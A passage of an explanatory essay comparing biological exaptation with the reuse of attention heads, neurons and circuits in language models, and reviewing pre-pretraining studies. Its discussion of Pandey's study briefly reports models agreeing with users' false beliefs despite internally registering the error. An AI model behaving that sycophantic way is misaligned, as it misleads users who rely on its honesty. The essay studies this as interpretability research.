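An unselected ability can also be a first step in evolving something more complicated. Szappanos and colleagues simulated this with the full *E. coli* network and a collection of 2,725 reactions from other organisms. They found 321 environments in which the network could grow only with additional reactions. In 118 of these, it needed two new reactions at once, which is hard to evolve if neither is useful alone.

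They identified 538 pairs of reactions that together made growth possible in at least one environment. In 40% of the pairs, one of the two reactions was useful alone in some other environment. For example, a cell needs two new reactions to live on the compound chorismate, but one of them is enough for it to live on the amino acid phenylalanine. A population that first adapted to phenylalanine would then be one step from using chorismate. But many pairs lead to the same environment through the same first reaction, so this route opened up only 8.5% of the 118 environments.

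The researchers also tested the idea in the laboratory with two related chemicals, propylene glycol and ethylene glycol. Among about 10¹¹ ordinary *E. coli* cells, they found none that could live on either. When they made the bacteria overproduce FucO, an enzyme that normally helps break down certain sugars, the bacteria could live on propylene glycol, and about 2 in every 100 million also acquired the ability to live on ethylene glycol. One such strain had extra copies of the gene for a second existing enzyme, AldA. Bacteria could live on ethylene glycol if they overproduced both enzymes but not if they overproduced only one, so this is an example of what is called recombination in neural networks.

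Researchers have to reconstruct evolutionary history to find out how often this happened in nature. Pang and Lercher (2015), in *The adaptive acquisition of single DNA segments drives metabolic evolution*, inferred which genes the ancestors of 53 *E. coli* strains had, then simulated what each ancestor could live on. Bacteria often take up DNA from other strains, and every new growth ability in the reconstructed history came from a single acquired segment. Only 10.6% of new abilities, and 19.0% of strongly improved ones, also relied on a segment acquired earlier in the family tree.

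The 10.6% figure counts only segments acquired since the strains' last common ancestor, so it does not measure the share of new abilities that reuse old parts. Each new segment also connected to hundreds of existing reactions, which is partly why one segment was enough, and the segment generally came from another bacterium. The share of new abilities that involve old parts could therefore be close to 100%, while the share in which a part changed its role could be far lower than 10.6%. Any such estimate depends on which parts count as old and how much of the new ability they must provide.

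### Are modular networks easier to reuse?

A network is modular if its parts form groups with many connections within each group and few between them. Modules should be easier to reuse, because a change to one is less likely to disturb the others. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) simulated how modules form and whether they help. Each network had ten genes, which were either active or inactive and could activate or repress one another. The simulation favoured networks whose genes settled into a particular pattern of activity.

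When selection favoured a second pattern while preserving the first, the networks usually became more modular. Genes with the same activity in both patterns formed one group, and genes that had to switch formed another. If all ten genes had to switch, modularity did not increase.

The researchers then evolved networks to produce three patterns and introduced a fourth. In 100 populations, the fourth pattern combined the activity of five genes from one earlier pattern with that of the other five from another. In another 100, the fourth pattern was random. Fitness rose much faster when the new pattern combined old ones. This supports the idea that recombination is easier than building something unfamiliar, but it does not isolate the effect of modularity, because the experiment varied the new pattern. A direct test would give the same new pattern to networks that differ only in how modular they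 are.

### Genes without a working predecessor

Evolution sometimes produces something new without reusing old working parts. Much of an organism's DNA does not code for proteins, and a stretch of it can become a gene if mutations allow the cell to read it and translate it into a useful protein. *Orphan and de novo Genes in Fungi and Animals* (Seçkin, Colinet and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that this has happened many times, although biologists long considered it too unlikely to matter.

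One of their examples is a protein that prevents ice from growing in the blood of Arctic codfish. A short piece of non-coding DNA duplicated repeatedly until it could code for a long chain of three repeating amino acids, which binds to ice. The loss of a single DNA letter then allowed cells to secrete the protein, and a rearrangement of the DNA supplied the signals that activate the gene. By Gould and Vrba's definition this could still be an exaptation, but the equivalent in a neural network would be forming a new circuit rather than repurposing an existing one.

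Other fish evolved antifreeze proteins by co-opting existing genes. *Genomics of cold adaptations in the Antarctic notothenioid fish radiation* describes how the antifreeze gene of Antarctic fish descends from a gene for a protein-cutting enzyme. Its protein nevertheless has almost the same repeating units as the codfish one. *Origin of an antifreeze protein gene in response to Cenozoic climate change* (Graham, Gauthier and Davies, 2022) traces a flounder's antifreeze gene to an antiviral gene.

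Estimates of how often genes arise from scratch start with orphan genes, which have no recognisable relatives in other species. Seçkin and colleagues report that these make up as much as 30% of protein-coding genes in yeast and fruit flies, and 4% to 15% in several other species, including humans. An orphan gene may have come from non-coding DNA, or it may be an old gene that has changed too much for its relatives to be recognised. In ants, 43.5% to 61.2% of the orphan genes specific to one species appear to have come from non-coding DNA. Across twelve species of fruit fly, the range is 8.7% to 39.2%.

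Researchers disagree about how common each origin is. Vakirlis, Carvunis and McLysaght (2020), in *Synteny-based analyses indicate that sequence divergence is not the main source…*, used the fact that genes often keep the same neighbours for millions of years. If a gene lies between the same two neighbours in two species, the versions probably share an ancestor even when their sequences no longer look alike. From such cases, Vakirlis et al. estimated that, on average, at most a third of orphan genes in yeast, flies and humans are old genes that changed beyond recognition. Weisman, Murray and Eddy (2020), in *Many, but not all, lineage-specific genes can be explained by homology detection failure*, calculated how soon search programs would fail to recognise a gene that changes at a steady rate. They found that this failure alone could account for many apparently new genes.

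Newer methods have not settled where orphan genes come from. *Machine learning can distinguish orphans that have resulted from sequence divergence* (Tassios, de Leuw and colleagues, 2025) classified about 30% of a set of orphan genes from gut bacteria as old genes that had diverged, but its method was only 70% to 90% accurate on simulated cases. Four studies listed genes they identified as coming from non-coding DNA in the same species of yeast, and no gene appeared on all four lists.

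### Does the comparison hold for trained networks?

Mutations arise at random, and selection then acts on the organisms that carry them. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which works differently. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that measures the network's error, and adjusts all the weights at once to reduce it:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

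Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The difference matters most for abilities that need two parts, neither of which is useful alone. Bacteria needed a stepping stone before they could grow on ethylene glycol because one change alone brought no benefit there. Suppose that in a network the benefit depends on the product of two weights, a × b. The gradient for a is then proportional to b, and vice versa. If both weights were zero, neither would change. But training normally starts from small random weights, so each weight gives the other a small gradient, and the two can grow together, slowly at first and then faster. Gradient descent may therefore depend less on old parts than evolution does, and a high rate of exaptation in cells is not evidence of a high rate in networks.

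Repurposing is also harder to separate from modification in a neural network, because training changes all the weights at once. A gene can acquire a switch that turns it on in a new tissue while its protein stays the same. But when a network starts using an attention head for something new, the same training step can change both the head's inputs and the head itself.

The hardest problem is determining what a component formed to do. Biologists who consider the word "exaptation" unnecessary raise a similar problem. The evolutionary biologist Joe Thornton, who defends the term, told Quanta Magazine that the distinction between adaptation and exaptation depends on what natural selection acted on. If mutations allow an enzyme to break down a pesticide in the environment, that ability is an adaptation. If a hormone that regulates one process comes to regulate a second, its role in the second is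 an exaptation, because selection did not produce the hormone for that role.

To apply Thornton's test to a network, researchers would need to separate the roles that training rewarded. But pretraining reduces a single number, the average error over all the tokens in the training text:

L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

Biologists can distinguish insulation from flight even though all adaptations contribute to survival and reproduction. Similarly, we can distinguish a component's original use from a later one even though both help to reduce L. If we described the component's purpose only as reducing L, that purpose would never change, and repurposing would be impossible.

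The same is possible for networks in principle. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so researchers could calculate how much each text contributed to a change in a weight. A head that formed mainly on stories would have a different history from one that formed mainly on code, although both reduce L. In practice, stories and code usually appear together throughout pretraining, and a head may respond to both from the start. This is another reason to judge a component by what it did at an earlier checkpoint. Its history is clearest when the data or the objective changes at a known time, as between pretraining and post-training.

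The percentages from metabolism do not carry over to networks, because they depend on chemistry and on a particular list of foods, but the explanation for them may. Glucose metabolisms can use fructose because the two tasks share most of their steps, and a network that has learned one task should likewise have much of what it needs for another with the same intermediate steps. The counting problem also carries over, since evaluators who split one skill into many test tasks will find more unplanned abilities in a model, just as counting glucose and fructose separately raises the exaptation index.

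Like an orphan gene, a circuit with no identifiable predecessor may not be new, which makes new circuits hard to count. If researchers can't find a predecessor in an early checkpoint, training may have built the circuit from scratch or changed an older one beyond recognition. Checkpoints saved at short intervals would help researchers tell which happened, because a circuit that changed gradually should still be recognisable from one checkpoint to the next.

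## Do language models use the same parts for different tasks?

Researchers usually look for reuse by finding the circuits for two tasks in a fully trained language model and counting the components that appear in both. This count measures sharing but doesn't show how the shared components developed. Sharing is still relevant to where new behaviour comes from, because a component that takes on a second use and keeps its first will appear in both circuits.

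### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues set the pattern for this research by comparing two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads each. In the first task, the model completes the sentence about Matthew and Robert with the name of the person who receives the ring. In the second, the prompt gives a worked example, then lists three objects (such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter) and asks what colour one of them is. The prompts look very different, but both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the text and copy it.

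The researchers found the circuits with path patching, a refinement of activation patching. In activation patching, a changed head can affect everything that comes after it, so it is unclear whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Path patching keeps the other later heads at their original values, so only one chosen route carries the change. The researchers began with the heads that act directly on the output, then looked for the heads that act on those, and worked backwards.

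The circuit for names has three steps. Some heads in the earlier layers detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads in the middle layers pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the mover heads away from "Robert". The mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Matthew", and copy it. Another head, a negative mover, attends to "Robert" and makes it a less likely answer.

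The circuit for colours also starts with heads that detect that "pencil" occurs both in the list and in the question. Different heads, called content gatherers, then bring information about the pencil to the end of the prompt, which steers the mover heads towards "blue". When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what the model would get by guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers made no difference.

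The two circuits contain 32 different heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) are in both. This proportion is called the Jaccard overlap. The other seven are the three inhibition heads and the negative mover, which only the names circuit uses, and the three content gatherers, which only the colours circuit uses.

In the colours task, GPT-2 Medium always names one of the three listed colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. The four heads from the names circuit are active during the task, but the inhibition heads spread their signal over all the colours instead of singling out the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%. The mover heads also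 attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from their role in the names circuit.

The researchers had to know the right answer to decide which colours to suppress, so they did not give the model a way to solve the task by itself. But the experiment shows that inhibition heads can steer mover heads among colours as well as among names. Similarly, the citrate transporter in *E. coli* worked as soon as a mutation made the cell produce it under the right conditions.

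### How much overlap would chance produce?

If one circuit has a heads, another has b, and both are random selections from a model's N heads, the expected number in common is

a × b / N

The names circuit has 29 of the model's 384 heads, and the colours circuit has 28. If the heads in each circuit were chosen at random, the two would share about two heads on average (29 × 28 / 384). They share about twelve times as many.

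This comparison makes almost any result look impressive. Important heads tend to lie in certain layers, which raises the overlap between any two circuits. For example, if both circuits could only use heads from the same half of the model, the expected number of shared heads would double to about four. A bigger problem is that some heads are useful for almost any text. Induction heads attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, so two otherwise unrelated tasks may both depend on them if their prompts contain repetition. A circuit for an unrelated task is therefore a better baseline than a random set of heads.

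Merullo and colleagues compare these circuits with the one for a less similar task, called greater-than. The model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to continue with a number above 32. The greater-than circuit consists of nine MLP blocks, which do most of the numerical comparison, and nine attention heads. It shares three heads with the names circuit and four with the colours circuit, and most of these are induction heads. Random sets of heads would share fewer than one on average (9 × 29 / 384 is about 0.7), so even these dissimilar tasks share four to six times as many heads as random sets would. The names and colours circuits overlap much more, sharing 25 of the 28 heads in the colours circuit, compared with three or four of the nine in the greater-than circuit.

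Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found a similar baseline of overlap between unrelated tasks in newer models. The study ranked attention heads by how much their output changed between true and false statements, and again by how much it changed when a user expressed a false belief instead of a correct one. In Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads. They shared only five when Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that involved no judgement of correctness. Unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment, overlapped at four to seven times the chance level.

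Pandey also points out that such multiples of chance are hard to compare across models. The study takes roughly the top √N of a model's N heads for each task, so two tasks would share about one head by chance. Complete overlap is then about 14 times chance in a model with 208 heads, but about 71 times chance in a model with 5,120. The fraction of heads shared is easier to interpret, and it ranged from 40% to 87% across twelve models. The overlap also remained significant in all eight models where Pandey compared it with random rankings that kept each head in its own layer.

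Even when random heads from the same layers serve as a control, there can be more than one explanation for why two tasks share heads. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave a small model prompts made of repeated symbols and selected the eight heads that most affected how it responded to the symbols' frequencies. They then asked the model, in ordinary English, which of two claims had more reports supporting it. Ablating the eight heads lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. This is good evidence that the two tasks share heads. But both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads may help to produce that answer and have little to do with weighing evidence.

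The 78% overlap between names and colours is also not typical, because Merullo and colleagues chose the colours task knowing it well and having noticed that it seemed to need the same strategy as the names task. Their early work on greater-than and on naming capital cities had found almost no overlap with the names circuit. A fuller analysis of capitals found that four of the seven attention heads in that circuit were mover heads from the names and colours tasks, but the rest of the circuit was mostly MLP blocks, so only a quarter of its components were shared.

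The result also held up poorly in larger versions of GPT-2. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. In XL, several of the important heads for names still behaved as mover heads on the colours task, so the model may contain many heads that can do this job and rely on different ones for each task. But size alone doesn't seem to prevent sharing. Pandey found that the two tasks shared 48 of their top 72 heads in Qwen2.5-72B, which is about fifty times as large as GPT-2 XL.

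### What counts as a part?

An attention head is a fairly large unit, and an MLP block is much larger. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether the choice of unit changes how much different tasks appear to share parts. It covered six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the names task and science exam questions, in five models with up to 4 billion weights. For each example, it selected the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effect on the model's answer. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples. The study did this once with whole heads and MLP blocks, and once with single MLP neurons.

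It then ablated each circuit and tested the model on every task. A task's specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that ablating the task's own circuit lowers accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit does on average. The table shows the results for two methods of estimating a part's effect.

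| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, first method | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, second method | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Share of one example's circuit that recurs across the task, first method | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, second method | 78.4% | 4.5% |

Tasks appear to share nearly all their parts when the parts are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but very few when they are individual neurons. Neither result is wrong, but some of the overlap between the larger parts is unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 parts, and on average at least 20 of these are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 20 blocks out of 26 must have at least 14 in common, regardless of the task. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and for names were identical. But each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains about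 9,200 neurons, so two tasks can both need the same block without using the same neurons inside it.

Few neurons recur even between two examples of the same task, so low overlap between tasks does not necessarily mean that each task has its own stable set. The gap shrinks from 29.4 to 18.1 points if the circuits include the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%. The study also tested features in one model and found much the same results as for neurons.

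The measured overlap also depends on the method used to select the circuits. For whole heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher comparing circuits from two studies could therefore conclude that two tasks share little only because the studies used different methods.

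Overlap need not rise steadily as circuits get larger. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the most important neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, as computer code and as word problems. All three formats shared a small group of top-ranked neurons, but lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format. Researchers can therefore find high or low overlap in the same model, depending on how many neurons they include.

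### Which tasks share neurons?

If neurons separate tasks so well, the next thing to ask is whether similar tasks share more of them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks fell into four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different correct answers. The researchers scored every neuron with a method called attribution patching:

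score = (activity on version 1 − activity on version 2) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron would change the model's preference between the two answers. The product estimates the effect of patching that neuron, without having to patch millions of neurons one at a time.

Among the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, the average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Ablating the top neurons for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in its domain, but by only 2.5 points on tasks outside it. Language was the most separate domain. Ablating the top neurons for a language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point elsewhere.

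These figures also show that above-chance overlap is weak evidence that tasks depend on the same neurons. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of a model's neurons, would have an overlap of about 0.05%. Tasks in different domains overlap about 60 times as much, yet removing one domain's neurons barely affects the others.

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which might explain the pattern without any shared reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which represents the meanings of words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This supports their interpretation, though GPT-2 differs from the other models in many ways besides reasoning ability. The within-domain average includes some nearly identical tasks, such as addition in digits and addition in words, which would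 raise it.

Other studies found less sharing. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, had little in common even with one another. But the five circuits were similar when measured by how well the circuit for one task could perform another. *Weight Patching* (2026) examined six instruction-following tasks and found limited overlap between tasks in the most important heads and neurons. Their roles were similar in each task, with heads routing information and neurons storing it and acting on it, but the particular heads and neurons differed.

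Overlap can also exaggerate how similar two circuits are. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) used an automatic method to look for the names circuit, which earlier researchers had mapped by hand. The smallest circuit the method found that contained at least 90% of the known components reproduced none of the model's behaviour when run alone. A circuit can fail because it lacks a few essential parts, so the number of parts two circuits share doesn't reliably show what either can do.

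### One skill in four formats

Sharing is easier to interpret when two tasks clearly require the same calculation. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they treated the top 1% of neurons as the circuit.

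| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit are also in the other. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and in Spanish (0.58). The correlation for Italian was 0.47, which is not significant with only 13 models.

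The results for single problems are more informative because they compare a model with itself. A model almost always got a problem written in words wrong when it made little use of its digits circuit. It was more likely to be right when it used the circuit heavily, but it still often failed. Using the digits circuit seems close to necessary for success but far from sufficient. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory to explain this relationship, and that their method identifies which neurons two formats share but not what those neurons compute.

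A model that solves "forty-four plus twenty-two" with the circuit it uses to add numbers written in digits is still using that circuit for addition, but on another kind of input. Whether this counts as repurposing depends on whether the circuit originally handled only digits.

### Can one head do different jobs?

An attention head may be part of two circuits and contribute something different to each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that when a model did the same task under two styles of prompt, 73% of the heads of one type were the same, and these heads produced the same outputs under both styles. When the model used the same head for different tasks, the head's outputs often differed.

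Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied this under tighter control. Their prompts described a small network with three possible links, A to B, B to C and A to C, and stated which were present. They then asked the model either whether there was a path from A to C through B or whether there was a direct link from A to C. Only this question changed, so any difference inside the model had to come from the task. They pushed a head's output up or down by a fixed amount and measured how later parts of the model responded.

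In the smallest of their five models, changing the instruction without changing the weights more than doubled the first head's influence on a third head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 on their scale. The first head's influence on a second head went from −0.0145 to almost zero.

In two larger models, Mohapatra and Bassett changed the model's internal state instead of the written instruction. The prompt still asked about the first fact, but they added a vector to early activations that pushed the model towards reading the second. Both models switched to the other answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers. In Gemma-2-9B, the second fact's share of the response rose by 79 percentage points in one later head and by 97 in another. Restoring either head to its original output undid less than 2% of the effect on the answer, so neither head alone caused much of the switch.

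Pandey found that when models agreed with a user on matters of opinion, where no answer is factually correct, many of the most important heads were the same as for factual claims. But the direction that heads wrote to the residual stream when agreeing with opinions was almost at right angles to the direction for factual error. The two behaviours would therefore seem to share a mechanism if we compared only which heads they use, but not if we compared directions.

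These results make it harder to show that training changed a component's function, because its apparent function can change between two prompts without any training. If researchers test an early checkpoint on one kind of prompt and a later checkpoint on another, they may mistake an effect of context for repurposing. They need to run the same prompts, covering both the old and the new use, on both checkpoints.

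### Sharing without a known history

Two behaviours can depend on exactly the same neurons. In *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, Candadai and Izquierdo (2018) simulated an agent with seven sensors connected to two motor neurons through a small network of interneurons. Its two tasks were to catch falling circles while avoiding falling lines, and to balance a pole. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly made random changes to the best agents' settings and kept the most successful agents.

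Each task needed at least two interneurons. Agents that evolved only to balance the pole were no better than random agents at sorting circles from lines, and agents that evolved only to sort were barely better than random at balancing. The best agent that evolved for both tasks also had just two interneurons. It scored 95.8% at sorting and 95.4% at balancing, about three points below the single-task agents. Since neither task is possible with one interneuron, this agent must use both neurons for each task. For part of the time, the neurons' activity while the agent tracked a circle was almost identical to their activity while it balanced the pole. The agent behaved differently in the two tasks because its position relative to the object was different.

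That agent was evolved first to balance a pole and then to do both tasks, so its neurons did take on a second use. But evolution kept changing the connections while the agent learned to sort, so this isn't a clean case of repurposing. Candadai and Izquierdo also evolved some agents for sorting first and others for both tasks from the start. All three schedules gave similar results, so we can't tell from an agent's success at both tasks which one its neurons served first.

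The shared heads in language models present the same problem, and many of them look general-purpose. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) identified a core of heads common to many circuits, which included every induction head in one model and seven of eight in another. An induction head copies whatever followed a word the last time it appeared. This is useful in stories, code and lists, so the head can join a new circuit without changing what it does. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) likewise found that searches on different tasks return different sets of heads that share a common core.

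*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined the 17 components that all six of its tasks share in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen are MLP blocks, whose function the study did not determine. One of the three attention heads focuses mostly on the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another attends to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in addition and the names in the names task.

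GPT-2's mover heads also fit this description, since they copy names, colours and capital cities. But the overlap alone doesn't show whether they copied all three from the start.

Looking for overlap between circuits can also miss repurposing. If a component takes on a new use and loses its old one, the finished model will contain no trace of the old circuit. Similarly, someone who studied only a flightless bird might never suspect that its ancestors used their feathers to fly. Researchers can learn more from models whose order of training they know.

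## Do parts formed on one kind of data go on to serve another?

Researchers can test for repurposing directly by training a network first on strings of brackets and then on English. They find the parts that formed during the bracket training and check whether the network later depends on them for English. Those parts cannot have formed for English, because the network had not yet seen any.

Researchers call the extra first stage pre-pretraining. Brackets and English share no tokens, so when switching to English, researchers usually discard the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which turns the final vector into predictions of the next token. *Logic Before Language* (2026), for example, trains a model on formal logic, then keeps only the layers in between and attaches random new embeddings and a new output layer for English. Any benefit from the logic training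 must then come from the attention heads and MLPs. But these keep changing during the English stage, so it isn't obvious that a head serving English is still the part that served logic.

### Brackets before English

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on artificial languages, then on Wikipedia in English, Japanese or Basque. In one artificial language, each closing bracket had to match the most recently opened one, as in ([]). In another, pairs could cross, as in ([)]. In all three human languages, models that began with crossing brackets made the best predictions, followed by those that began with nested brackets, repeated blocks of random tokens, and random tokens with no structure. Mixing 1% of crossing brackets into the nested ones also helped. The structure of the early data clearly affected later predictions,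 but these comparisons do not show which parts of the model accounted for the improvement.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) looked for parts formed on one kind of data that go on to serve another. They compared four artificial languages, using 160-million-weight models and about 665 million tokens of English web text.

| First-stage language | Example | Effect on predicting English |
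|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets of one type | ((())) | Helps |
| Nested brackets of several types | ([{}]) | Helps |
| Crossing brackets of several types | ([{])} | Helps most |
| Copying | 123123 | No help at any length tested |

Hu and colleagues trained a model on crossing brackets, then pruned the attention heads that mattered least for predicting brackets until half were left. They went back to the unpruned model, trained it on English, and ablated the heads that pruning had removed, replacing each with its average output. With only the surviving heads working normally, the model predicted English significantly better than it did with random sets of the same size. It also did better than with only the pruned heads working normally.

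The English model therefore depends especially on heads that had mattered for brackets. It also uses its other heads, since it did worse without them. On a grammar test, ablating these other heads harmed the model's judgements about word forms more than those about syntax and meaning, which fits the idea that the heads that mattered for brackets mainly track structure.

This is good evidence that the bracket stage influenced which heads the model later used for English. But half of a model's heads is a large set, and some of them may be in positions that matter for any text. A useful control would be to ablate the heads in the same positions in a model that had never seen brackets. If the surviving half did better than random sets there too, position could explain the result.

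Hu and colleagues also measured how much English the brackets could replace. A model with a billion weights reached a certain loss after 1.63 billion tokens of English. With a short bracket stage, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, including the brackets:

1 − 1.10 / 1.63 = 0.325, or about 33% fewer tokens

The bracket stage used only about 0.03 billion tokens, so by their calculation each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English. The improvement in the finished model was much smaller, at about 2% in perplexity according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026). Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss, and it roughly measures how many equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Late in training the loss falls so slowly that even a slight improvement can equal the effect of hundreds of millions of additional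 tokens.

Models first trained on random strings predicted English worse than models with no first stage, so not all early training helps. Too much bracket training also did harm. Crossing brackets worked best at 500 training steps, the shortest duration tested, and nested brackets of several types worked best at about 1,000. Even at the best duration, the model did worse on some of the grammar test's subtasks than it would have without bracket training.

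### Automata, sorting and molecules

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used data that resembled language even less. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state at each step based on their neighbours' states. Their grids had 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and a small neural network with random weights determined the rule for each change. They turned every block of four cells into one token, giving 10,000 possible tokens. Each sequence followed a different rule, so the language model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one.

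After training on 164 million of these tokens, models with 400 million to 3 billion weights went through ordinary pretraining. Their final perplexity was up to 6% lower than that of ordinary models in the main comparisons, and they reached the ordinary models' final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. The effects on reasoning tests were mostly small. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. A coding test showed no significant gain. The largest improvement was on BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of tasks, where the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

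To find out which parts of the network were responsible for the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset some of the weights to random values before the switch. Resetting the attention layers did the most harm. For web text, resetting the MLPs helped, which suggests that they had become too specialised in automata. The networks trained on automata also had 22 times as many heads that behave like induction heads as random networks did. Patterns repeat in both automata and text, so such heads could plausibly help with both. But random networks have very few of these heads, so 22 times as many may still be few.

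In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates. After 2 to 10 million such tokens, the models needed only 55% of the usual English data to reach the same loss, 67% of the usual code and 86% of the usual maths. In smaller tests, the benefit disappeared if the researchers shuffled the tokens within each sequence, so it depended on the order that the algorithm produced. Accuracy also fell sharply if they shuffled the trained weights within each layer before the next stage of training, which is evidence against the idea that the first stage merely brings the weights to a convenient size.

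Jiang and colleagues' results partly conflict with Lee and colleagues' on which components provide the benefit. Jiang and colleagues found that transferring only the attention layers worked best for pure code, but transferring only the MLPs was better for ordinary text. The two groups used different first-stage data, which may explain the difference. There seems to be no general rule about which type of component carries over.

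In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues built a model from the attention layers of one network, trained to remove duplicates, and the MLPs of another, trained on a cellular automaton. They then trained it on four tasks that included addition and finding a value in a long list. Its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 57.4% for a model without the earlier training and 80.6% for the best model using parts from a single source. This recombination shows that parts with different histories can work together after more training, but because the researchers chose the combination, it doesn't show that a network would combine them without help.

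Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, tested whether the same kind of data helps with chemistry. Their model first learned to reverse sequences or complete brackets, then trained on 250,000 molecules written as text, and finally learned to predict a property from a few labelled examples. Learning to reverse sequences lowered the error in predicting lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat) by 4.8%. On a dataset of 642 molecules there was no clear benefit, and four of the five first-stage tasks raised the average error. Training first on cellular automata did not clearly help on any dataset.

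Friedemann and colleagues also varied the length of the first stage without the general training on molecules. For four of their five tasks, the benefit peaked at an intermediate length and then disappeared, and the longest first stage often left the model worse off than having none. The benefit usually faded as the model came close to solving the first-stage task completely. It lasted longer when the researchers transferred only the attention layers, so some of the excess specialisation was probably in the MLPs. A part may be most reusable before training has fully fitted it to its first use.

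### How much of the benefit survives a better comparison?

A first stage of training on artificial data could help simply by compensating for poor starting weights, which would not involve repurposing. Stern and colleagues tested this by reproducing one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, in which a model with 400 million weights trains on about 9 billion tokens of web text. With the original settings, training first on data from cellular automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%. Stern and colleagues then made the random starting values of the embeddings much smaller. This change alone improved the model without automata by 9.0%, and adding automata no longer made a detectable difference.

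They did not retune the amount of automaton data for the new settings, so a small benefit might remain. In further experiments, they tuned the amount of artificial data and the starting weights for each method. Both brackets and automata helped when only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text were available. With 1 billion tokens, the benefit disappeared for models with the best starting weights.

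Those comparisons gave the artificial data extra computation. When Stern and colleagues held total computation fixed, models trained partly on artificial data never predicted natural text better than models trained only on natural text. This held even when the model had only 100 million tokens of text and trained on them repeatedly, and also for a model with 881 million weights and 50 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues had found that a first stage of training on automata worked better than a first stage on natural text, but in their comparison, as in most, the training schedule restarted between stages. Stern and colleagues found that such a restart makes the natural-text model worse, so they trained it without one.

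Results for brackets are also mixed. Stern and colleagues cite a replication in which Riazhskykh and others reproduced Hu and colleagues' gain under the original conditions but did not find it consistently with other model sizes, languages and ways of dividing text into tokens. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) disputes the explanation that training on brackets prepares a model for grammar.

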